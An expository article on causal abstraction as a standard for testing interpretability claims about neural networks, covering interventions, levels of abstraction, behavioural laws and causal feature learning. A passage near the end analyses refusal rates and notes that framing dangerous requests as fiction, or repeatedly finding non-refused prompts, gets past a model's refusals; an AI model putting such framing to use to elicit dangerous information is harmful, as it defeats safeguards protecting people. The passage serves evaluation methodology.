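# Causal abstraction: testing whether a higher-level description of a neural network is valid

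## Neural networks and algorithms as causal models

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a simple causal description of a system faithfully summarizes a more detailed one. Its central definitions date from the late 2010s, and researchers have used it to study weather patterns, human brains and artificial neural networks. For a neural network, the detailed description is the network itself. A large language model has billions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and produces billions of activations (the intermediate values between input and output) when it processes a long document. The simple description is usually a sentence or a short algorithm. For example, someone studying a small network trained on arithmetic might conclude that it adds the first two numbers and then the third. Causal abstraction defines when such a description is true of the network and not only a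 good fit to its outputs.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that we already know every low-level causal fact about a deep learning model, since we have its weights and the formulas that use them, but that these facts convey almost no understanding. Millière and Buckner (2024) similarly note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could write out a whole language model as a giant composite function and still have no explanation of why it behaves as it does in a particular case. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for intelligible algorithms inside networks, therefore has to simplify, and a simplification can be wrong. Plausible accounts of a network's inner workings are easy to invent, and causal abstraction provides a standard for testing them.

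### Causal models, contexts and interventions

The theory treats both the neural network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. In most models of computation, no variable depends on itself, directly or indirectly, so we can find all the values by starting with the variables that depend on no others and applying the rules in order. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe this as running the computation forward, and it gives each variable exactly one value.

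The inputs are the variables whose values come from outside the model and don't depend on other variables. A context is one complete setting of the inputs. For example, (1, 3, 5) is a context for a network that adds three numbers, and a prompt is a context for a language model.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value in place of the one its rule would give. Later variables are then computed by their own, unchanged rules. Earlier variables keep their values, because the intervention cuts the link from them to the variable it sets. Intervening therefore differs from observing. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm, but pushing its needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. The theory can also accommodate operations that alter a rule without replacing it with a constant.

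### A forward pass as a causal model

A network's forward pass, the computation from input to output, already fits this definition. Each activation is a variable, and its rule is a formula set by the weights, typically a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations followed by a simple non-linear function. The same input always gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences between machines. A language model's forward pass outputs a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The only randomness comes afterwards, when the software samples a token according to those scores.

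*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a toy network that takes three digits x₁, x₂ and x₃, has three hidden units h₁, h₂ and h₃, and outputs y, the sum of the digits. The table below shows the full network, and its last row gives a variant that differs only in its output weights.

| Variable | Rule | Value on (1, 3, 5) | Value after setting h₁ to 100 |
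|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x₁ + x₂ | 4 | 100 |
| h₂ | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 9 | 9 |
| h₃ | x₃ | 5 | 5 |
| y in the original network | h₂ | 9 | 9 |
| y in the variant | h₁ + h₃ | 9 | 105 |

In the original network, h₁ holds the sum of the first two digits on every input. A probe (a separate model trained to predict some quantity from activations) would recover that sum without error. But changing h₁ never affects the output, so the claim that this network adds the first two digits and then the third is false, even though its answers are right. The claim is true of the variant, which has the same hidden activations and outputs on every input, so only an intervention can distinguish the two networks.

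Interventions like this are easy to perform on a network but rare almost everywhere else. A medical researcher has to worry about unmeasured causes, experiments that would be unethical, and the fact that no patient can both take a drug and not take it. None of these problems applies to a network whose weights are available. Geiger and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that networks are closed and controlled systems, so the standard difficulties of limited observation do not arise. A researcher can run one input, record everything, and run the same input again with a single activation changed, which neuroscientists cannot do with brains.

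Even with full access to the network, a researcher must still propose which group of activations corresponds to each step of the algorithm. A network has a great many variables to choose from, compared with an algorithm's handful, and a layer of only 100 activations has about 10³⁰ subsets. In a blog post on causal abstraction, the Stanford AI Lab calls the number of such proposals astronomically large. Considering quantities spread across many activations at once adds more possibilities.

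### Two ways to add three numbers

The toy network already has two rival descriptions, and it is worth setting them out as causal models in their own right. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses the word "algorithm" for any hypothesis about how a task can be solved, expressed as a deterministic causal model. For the task of adding three numbers, one algorithm starts with the first pair:

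S = x₁ + x₂, then y = S + x₃.

Another starts with the last pair:

T = x₂ + x₃, then y = x₁ + T.

Either of these could serve as a high-level model, which is a simple causal model that someone proposes as a summary of the network. The network is the low-level model.

With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 contexts, and the two algorithms give the same output in all of them because addition is associative. A table of 1,000 stored answers would also give the same outputs. So even if a researcher tested a network on all 1,000 inputs and found no mistakes, the test would not show which order the network uses, or whether it forms an intermediate sum at all.

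Intervening on the intermediate variable can make the two algorithms give different outputs. In the context (1, 3, 5), fixing the intermediate sum at 9 makes the first-pair algorithm output 9 + 5 = 14 and the last-pair algorithm output 1 + 9 = 10. In general, fixing the sum at v makes the first-pair algorithm output v + x₃, whatever the first number is, and the last-pair algorithm output v + x₁, whatever the third number is.

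To test a network against the first-pair algorithm, researchers make the corresponding change to its activations and check whether it gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Formally, intervening on the network and then summarising the result must agree with summarising first and then intervening on the algorithm. In practice, the replacement activations usually come from a run of the same network on a different input. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, the network runs on (1, 3, 5) and the replacement activations come from a run on (4, 5, 6). S is 9 for the second input, so a network that uses the first-pair algorithm should change its answer from 9 to 14. T is 11, so a network that uses the last-pair algorithm should change its answer to 12.

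Rival hypotheses often predict different behaviour on some inputs, and then testing a wider set of inputs is enough to expose the wrong one. Millière and Buckner recount such a case from 2023. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on standard tests of reasoning about other people's false beliefs, but much worse once a second researcher made small changes to the stories. The changes were informative because a model that understood the stories would answer the altered versions differently from one that had memorised answers. But behavioural testing cannot distinguish two algorithms that give the same output for every possible input.

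Large language models provide cases of this harder kind. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model's activations for months form a circle, which suggests that it might find the answer by moving around the circle, working modulo 12 throughout. It might instead treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14 as in ordinary addition, and then convert 14 to February. Both procedures give the same answer to every question.

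To test whether the model counted in twelves or used ordinary addition, the researchers copied part of its internal state from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt. If the model had been counting in twelves, a month question whose sum is 14 would leave no 14 to copy. The model gave the number that ordinary addition predicts in over 60% of cases, including answers that were too high by exactly 100 (114 for 14), and it never answered with a month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as two whose answer is March but whose sums are 3 and 15, produced different numbers. When the researchers instead copied from "6+8=" into a month question, the model answered February about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. These results are good evidence against counting in twelves at that stage of the computation. They are weaker evidence that the model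 used only ordinary addition, since a sizeable minority of the swaps into addition prompts did not give the predicted number.

### Claims about internal steps and claims about behaviour

"The network computes x₁ + x₂ and then adds x₃" is a claim about internal steps. Other high-level claims concern only inputs and outputs, such as "three even digits lead to an even output" or "raising x₃ by one raises the output by one". Such a claim is called a behavioural law, which is a general claim that inputs of one kind lead a model to outputs of another kind, with a stated domain and error. An example for a language model would be that it refuses requests for a certain class of dangerous information, whatever language the request is in.

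A behavioural law is still a causal claim, because giving a model an input is an intervention on its input variables. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues therefore represent any behaviour as a causal model with two variables, an input and an output that depends on it. The law doesn't describe what happens between input and output, so the law about even digits is true of the first-pair algorithm, the last-pair algorithm, both toy networks and the table of stored answers.

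If the first-pair algorithm exactly summarizes a network on all digit inputs, including its outputs, then every law that holds of the algorithm on digits also holds of the network on digits. But the fact that the network obeys those laws doesn't imply that the algorithm summarizes it, so a claim about steps is stronger than a claim about laws and needs more evidence. Someone who only wants to know whether a model will refuse a class of requests may not need to know the steps.

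There are two main reasons to want mechanistic explanations. Millière and Buckner give the first, which comes from the philosophy of science. A mechanistic explanation shows where one could intervene to change the outcome, while an explanation that only shows the outcome follows from a law does not. The second is that mechanistic explanations can help predict what a model will do on untested inputs. The Stanford AI Lab warns that behavioural evaluations become a poor guide when a model meets inputs unlike those in the evaluation. If a law holds because of a known sequence of steps, and the same steps operate on the new inputs, the law should still hold. The second condition is a substantial assumption, because a network may use a different procedure on unfamiliar inputs, and evidence about familiar ones does not rule that out.

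Certifying a claim of either kind means stating a domain, a set of interventions and an error bound, and then showing that the claim holds within them. The domain is the set of contexts that the claim covers, so a certificate for the digits 0 to 9 does not apply to 10 or −3.

For a behavioural law, the interventions are just choices of input, but a claim about steps also requires changes to the intermediate variables, and it matters which changes. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues illustrates its method with the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). Carrying S over from the second input to the first gives 9 + 3 = 12, and carrying T over gives 1 + 11 = 12. The example shows how the procedure works, but it could not distinguish a network that adds the first pair first from one that adds the last pair first. The outputs coincide whenever the first and third digits differ by the same amount between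 the two inputs, which happens for 6.7% of randomly chosen pairs of digit inputs. A certificate that reported only "we changed the intermediate sum and the network agreed" would leave open whether the change could have shown a disagreement.

The error bound is necessary because trained networks seldom match a simple algorithm perfectly, and it can be defined in several ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) counts an interpretation as faithful to a given degree when its output stays within a distance η of the output of the part of the network it describes. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues let the user choose how to measure the distance between two results, how much weight to give each intervention, and how to combine the distances into one number. They add that safety may require a perfectly faithful description for some kinds of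 input, while a looser one is enough for the rest.

For the three-digit adder, a researcher can verify a certificate by brute force. Checking a behavioural law takes at most 1,000 runs, and trying every way of transferring S from one input to another takes a million. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, which is too many to check exhaustively, so a researcher has to use mathematical proof or a sample. A sample can support an estimate of the average error over the prompts and interventions from which it was drawn, but it cannot bound the worst-case error without further assumptions.

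## Exact abstraction: when two levels agree under intervention

In a small system, we can test whether a simple model exactly summarises a detailed one by checking every case. For example, a detailed model might have three binary neurons n₁, n₂ and n₃, each of which copies its own input, and an output y that equals 1 if at least two neurons are on. A high-level model M_H could summarise the neurons by how many are on. It would have two variables: a count C, which runs from 0 to 3, and an output Y, which equals 1 when C is at least 2.

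Three functions connect this model to the low-level model M_L. The abstraction map τ turns each low-level state into a high-level state, so it sends (n₁, n₂, n₃, y) to (n₁ + n₂ + n₃, y). The context map τ_U does the same for contexts and turns the three inputs into their sum. The intervention map ω turns a low-level intervention into the high-level intervention it implements. For example, setting the neurons to (1, 1, 0) implements setting C to 2. If M(u, i) stands for the state that a model reaches in context u under intervention i, the two levels agree when

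τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every context u and every allowed intervention i.

On the left-hand side, we intervene on the network, run it and summarise the result. On the right-hand side, we summarise the context and the intervention first, then run the high-level model. Suppose the inputs are (0, 0, 1) and we set the neurons to (1, 1, 0). On the left, the network outputs 1, and we summarise its state as a count of 2 and an output of 1. On the right, we summarise the context as 1 and the intervention as setting C to 2, and the high-level model also outputs 1. The empty intervention changes nothing, and when it is allowed, the condition includes ordinary agreement on inputs and outputs.

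In a modified version of the example, the neurons have weights 2, 1 and 1, and y equals 1 when the weighted sum is at least 2.

| Neurons (n₁, n₂, n₃) | Count | y with weights 1, 1, 1 | y with weights 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

With the new weights, the states (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have the same count but different outputs. Changing the rule for Y cannot fix the summary, because setting the neurons to either state implements the same high-level intervention, C = 1, and the high-level model can give only one output for that intervention in any given context.

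A medical puzzle has the same structure. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) describes how some diet experiments found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, and in the paper's account, LDL harms the heart and HDL protects it. Two diets can therefore raise the total equally and have opposite effects, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect on the heart.

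The same paper also proves that averages work under certain conditions. Suppose each of m outputs is a weighted sum of n inputs plus noise, and we only intervene on all the inputs together, all the outputs together, or both. If each input's weights across the outputs add up to the same total a, the average output equals an/m times the average input, plus noise, and the model of the two averages is exact. (The 2017 paper prints the coefficient as a/m, but an/m is correct.) The count in the three-neuron vote also works because the weights are equal.

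### From exact to uniform transformations

The agreement equation doesn't specify which maps are acceptable or which interventions we must check. Researchers answered these questions in stages. They made each of the first two revisions to the original definition because some pairs of models satisfied the definition at the time, even though nobody would call one model a summary of the other.

Rubenstein and colleagues gave the first definition, the exact transformation, for probabilistic causal models, which add a probability distribution over contexts. Each allowed intervention i on the low-level model produces a distribution over low-level states, which τ maps to a distribution over high-level states. The high-level model M_H is an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every allowed i, this mapped distribution equals the one M_H produces under ω(i).

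The definition requires ω to be surjective and to preserve order. Surjectivity means that every allowed high-level intervention is the image of at least one low-level intervention. Otherwise the high-level model could predict the effects of interventions that nobody can carry out. Preserving order means that if one intervention is part of a larger one, its image is part of the larger one's image.

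Rubenstein and colleagues show why the second condition, preserving the order of interventions, is needed. In their example, X₁ and X₂ always cancel when left alone, and the high-level variable Y₁ is their sum. We can then match every distribution by pairing "do nothing" at the low level with "set Y₁ to 0" at the high level, and "set X₂ to 0" with "do nothing". But this pairing treats an untouched low-level system as an altered high-level one. Preserving order rules it out, because doing nothing is part of every intervention.

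Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that the definition is still far too permissive, because a convenient choice of probabilities can hide differences between models. They take two unrelated models, for example one of a chess program and one of the weather. They give each model a distribution that puts all its probability on one context, and they allow only the empty intervention. If τ sends every state of the first model to the one state that the second model actually reaches, the distributions match. A map in the other direction can be built the same way, so each model is an exact transformation of the other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) adds less extreme cases, in which τ rearranges equally probable values and the transformation remains exact although the rearrangement has no causal meaning.

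Beckers and Halpern fix this by requiring a match for every distribution over low-level contexts, and they call the resulting relation a uniform transformation. Some of these distributions put all their probability on a single context, so a disagreement can no longer go undetected because it occurs only in contexts with probability zero. They prove that M_H is a uniform transformation of M_L exactly when some context map τ_U satisfies the agreement equation in every context. The proof assumes that the allowed interventions are countable, which always holds for a network on a digital computer. The definition can then be stated without probability, which suits neural networks because their forward passes are deterministic. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) uses a different formalism that requires agreement under intervention independently of probabilities, so the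 choice of distribution cannot mask a difference.

Both relations also compose. If one model summarises a second, and the second summarises a third, then the first summarises the third, with the maps applied one after another. A researcher can therefore simplify a network in stages and check each stage separately.

### Deriving the intervention map from the state map

A uniform transformation still allows the modeller to choose ω freely, and Beckers and Halpern show how to abuse that freedom. Suppose two models each have binary variables X₁ and X₂. In the first model X₂ copies X₁, and in the second X₂ copies an input of its own. The allowed interventions set X₁ in the first model and set both variables to the same value in the second. τ leaves every state unchanged, and ω pairs "set X₁ to 1" with "set both to 1", and likewise for 0. Both variables end up with the chosen value in either model,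 so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though X₁ affects X₂ only in the first.

The maps τ and ω conflict. If τ identifies X₁ in one model with X₁ in the other, then setting X₁ in one should correspond to setting X₁ in the other.

A second counterexample depends on the choice of τ. It adds to any model a switch that affects every other variable. The variables follow their old rules when the switch is 1 and arbitrary new rules when it is 0. If τ maps every state of the original model to a state where the switch is 1, the enlarged model is a uniform transformation of the original, even though it is more detailed and half of its content corresponds to nothing in the original.

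The definition of a τ-abstraction closes both loopholes. It requires τ to be surjective, so every high-level state must summarise at least one low-level state, and it requires the same of τ_U. It also derives ω from τ instead of letting the modeller choose it.

The derivation works because an intervention that fixes some variables picks out the set of states in which those variables have the chosen values. To find the image of a low-level intervention, we apply τ to every low-level state consistent with it. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states consistent with some high-level intervention, that intervention is the image. At most one high-level intervention can fit, and if none does, the low-level intervention has no image.

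In the three-neuron vote, fixing the neurons at (1, 1, 0) leaves only the output free. Applying τ gives the two high-level states in which C is 2, which are the states consistent with setting C to 2. Fixing only n₁ at 1 has no image, because the count can then be 1, 2 or 3, so the intervention neither fixes the count nor allows every value.

This gap arises because the summary keeps only the count. Turning on n₁ leaves the count at 1 in the context (1, 0, 0) but raises it to 2 in the context (0, 1, 0). Both contexts start with the same count, so the count alone doesn't determine the intervention's effect. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the general reason: when τ groups variables, some low-level interventions amount to only part of an intervention on a high-level variable. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024) describes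 one response, from Massidda and colleagues (2023), who extended the theory to soft interventions, which change a variable's rule without necessarily fixing its value.

The summary covers a third of the possible interventions on the vote. Each of the four low-level variables can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, which gives 3⁴ = 81 interventions. Only the 27 that set all three neurons or none of them have an image in the count model, whether or not they also set the output. The other 54 set one or two neurons, and the count model doesn't describe their effects.

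### Strong and constructive abstraction

A τ-abstraction needs to agree only on the interventions the modeller allows, so the modeller can still leave out inconvenient ones. In the earlier example, the network has weights 2, 1 and 1, and under the false description Y equals 1 when the count is at least 2. Testing all 27 interventions in all eight contexts gives 216 comparisons, of which nine fail. Eight failures come from setting the neurons to (1, 0, 0), once in each context, and the ninth comes from making no intervention when the inputs are (1, 0, 0).

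If we remove those two interventions from the allowed set, all 200 remaining comparisons succeed, and the count model qualifies as a τ-abstraction of the network even though it misdescribes it. The model keeps 14 of the 15 possible high-level interventions, including setting C to 1, because (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) still implement it.

Strong abstraction doesn't let the modeller choose which interventions to compare. The two levels must agree on every low-level intervention that has a high-level image, and those images must include every possible high-level intervention. The count is a strong abstraction of the equal-weights network, but not of the network with weights 2, 1 and 1. For the equal-weights network, all 216 comparisons succeed, and the images of the 27 low-level interventions include all 15 high-level ones.

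Beckers and Halpern give examples where strong abstraction is too strict, but they don't motivate this step with a counterexample to τ-abstraction. In one example, the low-level model describes a falling object by its velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model describes it by its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, because velocity and height can still vary, so the derived ω maps this intervention to the empty one. But in any context where the object is moving and above the ground, changing the mass does change the energies, so the two levels disagree and strong abstraction fails. If we allow only the empty intervention and interventions that set velocity, height and mass together, the energy model is a sensible τ-abstraction.

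Another example involves high-level variables that overlap. Suppose a grid of 100 × 100 pixels is summarised by the number of black pixels in its upper half and the number in its left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can never differ by more than 2,500. Any intervention on the pixels that fixes the upper count therefore limits the left count, so the high-level intervention "set only the upper count" has no low-level counterpart. Beckers and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with the ideal gas law, where it is unclear what it would mean to change the temperature while holding pressure and volume constant.

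Constructive abstraction, the strictest relation in the sequence, prevents this kind of overlap. It is a strong abstraction in which we divide the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, and τ computes each high-level variable from its own group alone. There may also be a leftover group that τ ignores. The vote qualifies, with the three neurons in one group and the output in another. So does a larger election that Beckers and Halpern describe, in which 99 voters respond to two advertisements and the summary records the total votes of three blocs of 33 and which side wins.

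Beckers and Halpern did not add this last restriction in response to a known counterexample either. They conjecture that every strong abstraction is also constructive, given a few minor technical conditions, but they had not proved this when they wrote the paper. They expect constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice, and it is the natural kind for a claim such as "these neurons store the sum of the first two digits".

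In their version for neural networks, Geiger and colleagues let τ leave some states of a group without a high-level value, which Beckers and Halpern do not allow. A group of neurons can then represent a digit even though most of its possible activations represent none. They also extend the theory to cases where separate groups of neurons are not enough because the high-level variables correspond to rotated or non-linear coordinates of the activations.

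### Three operations that build a constructive abstraction

Geiger and colleagues prove that any such grouping breaks down into three simpler operations, carried out in order. We can illustrate them by adding to the vote a fourth neuron that copies n₁ and affects nothing else.

The first operation, marginalisation, removes variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. Here it removes the fourth neuron. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, this is exact if the variable affects no other variable, or if the model is acyclic and no allowed intervention acts on the variable. The fourth neuron meets the first condition. Removing a neuron that did affect the output would be exact only if we allowed no interventions on it.

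Variable merge then combines each group into a single variable without losing information. The neurons n₁, n₂ and n₃ become one variable with eight possible values, from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1).

Value merge simplifies those values by treating several of them as one. In the vote, it reduces the eight patterns to four counts. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a trainer has taught a bird to peck at anything red. Saying that a crimson target caused the bird to peck suggests that a scarlet one would not have. Merging all the shades into "red" removes that false suggestion and keeps the information that determines whether the bird pecks.

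The decomposition helps to locate an error. With weights 2, 1 and 1, marginalisation and variable merge still work, but the count fails because the value merge combines (1, 0, 0) with (0, 1, 0). Merging the patterns by their weighted sum instead gives an exact summary with five values, from 0 to 4. Merging them into two values, according to whether the weighted sum reaches 2, is also exact, and so is leaving all eight patterns separate. Several descriptions can therefore be exact, and Rubenstein and colleagues note that their theory offers no criterion for choosing among them.

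By the mid-2020s the literature contained many related definitions of abstraction, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) shows that many of them share a common form. The paper uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about processes and how they combine, to define an abstraction as a natural transformation. This is a family of maps between two systems such that applying a map before or after a process gives the same result. The agreement equation has this form, with τ and τ_U as the maps and running the model as the process. Exact transformations and constructive abstractions are special cases, as are several variants developed for testing neural networks.

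Lorenz and Tull also distinguish two directions in which an abstraction can relate interventions. The map ω goes upward, from a specific low-level intervention to its high-level image. A constructive abstraction also has a downward form, which gives the group of low-level variables to intervene on for each high-level variable. They argue that the downward form is more fundamental. It also matches how people usually work on networks, since a researcher starts with a step in an algorithm and looks for the neurons that carry it out. Their approach also leads to a relation that is stricter than constructive abstraction because it requires each rule of the high-level model to correspond to a piece of the low-level model.

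### What the allowed interventions decide

All of these relations hold relative to a set of interventions. If two models agree on every intervention in a set, they also agree on every subset of it, but adding interventions can make a valid description invalid. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that their examples, including the one about averages, would stop being exact if they allowed more low-level interventions.

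At one extreme, we could allow only the empty intervention, so that the agreement equation requires only that the two models match when we change nothing. The original toy network for adding three digits passes this test against the algorithm that starts by adding the first two digits, even though that algorithm is a false description of the network. The disagreement appears only when we also allow interventions on h₁, which has no effect on the network's output.

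Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three operations with an example that shows how easily a restricted set can go unnoticed. Their network computes the larger of two positive numbers x₁ and x₂. One hidden unit holds x₁ − x₂, or 0 if that is negative, and another holds x₂ − x₁, or 0 if that is negative. A third holds x₁ + x₂, and the output is half the sum of the three. On the input (1, 3), the units hold 0, 2 and 4, and the output is 3. The high-level model replaces the first two units with a yes-or-no variable for whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and outputs x₁ if the value is yes and x₂ if it is no.

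The two models agree on every input, so the description is exact if we allow interventions only on the inputs. Geiger and colleagues present it as a constructive abstraction, but it fails under the full definition, which also allows interventions on the hidden units. Suppose we keep the input (1, 3) and set the first two hidden units to 7 and 0. At the high level, this sets the yes-or-no variable to "yes", so the high-level model selects x₁ and outputs 1. The network outputs (7 + 0 + 4) / 2 = 5.5, because it uses the size of the difference carried by the hidden units as well as its direction.

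There can be good reasons to restrict the set of interventions, since some are impossible to perform and others are of no interest. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a room with two light bulbs and a window, where we can remove the bulbs but have no curtains to block the daylight. A model of the room needn't cover interventions on the daylight. In the energy example, allowing interventions that change only the mass would have ruled out a summary that physicists find useful.

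The restriction has to appear in the claim because it changes what the claim covers. Beckers and Halpern give a case in which the two levels agree only if every allowed intervention keeps a certain variable at 0, which excludes even the empty intervention, where the system is left alone. The higher-level description is then correct for the system with that variable held at 0, but it hasn't been validated for predicting the system's ordinary behaviour.

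For a neural network, the choice is usually between setting activations to arbitrary values and using only values that the network produces itself. Arbitrary values include ones that a neuron never reaches on a real input, so a description that agrees even then is very strong. Lorenz and Tull distinguish a weaker relation, interchange abstraction, which requires agreement only when the new values come from the low-level model's own runs on other inputs. A network can meet that requirement and still depart from the high-level model when an intervention sets its activations to values that no input would produce.

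## Laws about behaviour alone: grouping inputs and outputs

A behavioural law needs only a very small high-level model. It has one variable for the category of the input, one for the category of the output, and a rule that leads from the first to the second. The low-level model is the whole network, treated as a function f from inputs to outputs. If C(x) is the category of an input x and E(y) is the category of an output y, the agreement condition becomes

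E(f(x)) = g(C(x)) for every input x in the domain,

where g is the high-level rule. A suitable g exists exactly when any two inputs in the same category lead to the same output category. We can check this just by running the network.

Suppose we sort the three-digit adder's inputs into "all digits even" and "at least one digit odd", and its outputs into even and odd. All 125 inputs in the first category have an even sum. Of the 875 inputs in the second, 375 have an even sum and 500 have an odd one, so that category does not determine whether the output is even or odd. The law that three even digits lead to an even output is true, but it covers only the first category, and the model with both categories is not an abstraction of the adder. If we instead sort the inputs by whether they contain an even or an odd number of odd digits, all inputs in the same category give the same output category,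 and the model is exact.

A language model usually samples its reply, so a prompt leads to a probability of refusal rather than a fixed answer. The condition then requires every prompt in a category to have the same probability of refusal. The statement "The model refuses 95% of requests of this kind" meets this condition if each such request has a 95% chance of refusal. People often use the same sentence to report an average over test prompts, which can be 95% even if the probability varies from prompt to prompt.

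### Why raising total cholesterol has no single effect

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) works through the cholesterol puzzle with invented numbers. Each type of cholesterol is either low or high, and the total is low, medium or high. The table gives the risk of heart disease in the paper's main example and in a variant.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk in the main example | Risk in the variant |
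|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

In the main example, a treatment that sets the total to medium can produce a risk of 10% or 80%, depending on which type it leaves high. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous, because the value of the total doesn't determine the values of the underlying causes. They point out that a randomised trial of one drug would not reveal the problem, because it would produce only one figure, with no indication that another drug with the same effect on the total could produce a very different one. They consider it more honest to report the whole range of effects, to assign probabilities to the different ways of reaching the total, or to answer "can't tell".

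Passive observation gives yet another number. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so about 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease. Neither way of having a medium total carries a 61% risk; the figure is an average of the two risks, weighted by how common each way is in this population.

In the variant, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 30% risk of heart disease, so raising or lowering the total has a definite effect on that risk. But the example also includes a second disease that depends only on HDL, affecting 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL, so setting the total to medium still has no single effect on that disease. The same grouping of causes can therefore be valid for one outcome and invalid for another. Similarly, prompts that all have the same effect on refusals may differ in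 their effect on another outcome, such as factual accuracy.

### A refusal rate that depends on the mix

Suppose a category of dangerous requests is split equally between direct requests for information and requests for the same information as part of a story. A model refuses 99% of the direct requests and 60% of the fictional ones. An evaluator who samples the category at random will find a refusal rate of about 79.5%. A larger sample will make that estimate more precise, but it still won't match the refusal rate for either kind of request.

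The figure holds only for an equal mix. If a share p of the requests is direct, the model refuses (60 + 39p)% of them all. It refuses 95.1% when nine requests in ten are direct and 63.9% when one in ten is. The choice of prompts within the category can move the rate anywhere from 60% to 99%.

People who want an answer will not choose their requests at random. If each attempt is independent, someone who makes five fictional requests has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. That chance would be only 68% if every request in the category had a 79.5% chance of refusal.

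The obvious fix is to split the category and state a law for each subtype. The evaluator can instead keep the category and state the mix of subtypes, which makes the law a claim about an average over a probability distribution of ways to make the request. A third option is to state a bound, such as "The model refuses at least 60% of these requests, in any mix of the two subtypes." This bound is true of the whole category, but it is much less reassuring than 79.5%.

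All of this assumes that each subtype is uniform. A 60% refusal rate could mean that the model refuses each fictional request with 60% probability, or that it always refuses 60% of the requests and never refuses the other 40%. Trying each prompt once cannot distinguish these cases, but trying each one repeatedly can. In the second case, someone who finds the right prompts can avoid refusals entirely.

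### Finding the categories from their effects

In the refusal example, we already knew which difference between requests mattered. When we don't know this in advance, we can derive the categories from the effects. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) does this for images that influence a behaviour. It places two images in the same class if showing either one makes the behaviour equally likely. These classes form the causal partition. Once we know them, we can predict the effect of showing any image by testing one image from each class.

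Data collected without experiments give a different grouping, the observational partition. It puts two images in the same class if the behaviour is as frequent when one occurs as when the other does. The two partitions can differ when a hidden factor influences both the image and the behaviour.

In their running example, a hidden factor is present half the time. When present, it puts a vertical bar in the image and makes the behaviour more likely. A horizontal bar appears independently half the time, and seeing it also makes the behaviour more likely. Suppose the behaviour has a baseline probability of 10%, the hidden factor adds 30 percentage points and a horizontal bar adds 40.

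| Bars in the image | Probability when the image occurs naturally | Probability when an experimenter shows the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% |
| Vertical only | 40% | 25% |
| Horizontal only | 50% | 65% |
| Both | 80% | 65% |

In natural data, a vertical bar is a sign that the hidden factor is present. When an experimenter chooses the image, the hidden factor is present half the time whatever the image contains, so it adds 15 points on average. A vertical bar therefore helps predict the behaviour but does not affect it, so the observational partition has four classes and the causal partition has only two, images with a horizontal bar and images without one.

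A similar problem can arise with records of conversations with a language model if they contain only the user's messages. For example, a company might instruct its model to refuse more often in a product for children, where homework questions are also common. Homework questions would then appear to cause refusals even if they had no effect. Recording the complete input avoids this problem. The reply depends only on the input and random sampling, so no hidden factor can influence both the input and the reply.

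### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In the table, the causal partition merges classes of the observational partition and never splits one. Chalupka and colleagues prove in their Causal Coarsening Theorem that this holds for almost all probability distributions that fit their model and produce a given observational partition. In these cases, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one, so images in the same observational class have the same causal effect.

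The model assumes that there are finitely many possible images and that the hidden factors and the behaviour take discrete values. It also assumes that the behaviour comes after the image and is not represented in it, so the behaviour cannot influence what the image shows. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the theorem to continuous variables by sorting their values into bins.

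"Almost all" means all except a set of distributions with zero volume in the space of possible distributions. The example becomes an exception if the hidden factor adds 40 points, as much as the horizontal bar does. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar then have the same observed probability, 50%, but showing them gives probabilities of 30% and 70%, respectively. The observational partition puts both kinds in one class, and the causal partition splits that class. If the hidden factor adds slightly more or less than 40 points, the observed probabilities differ.

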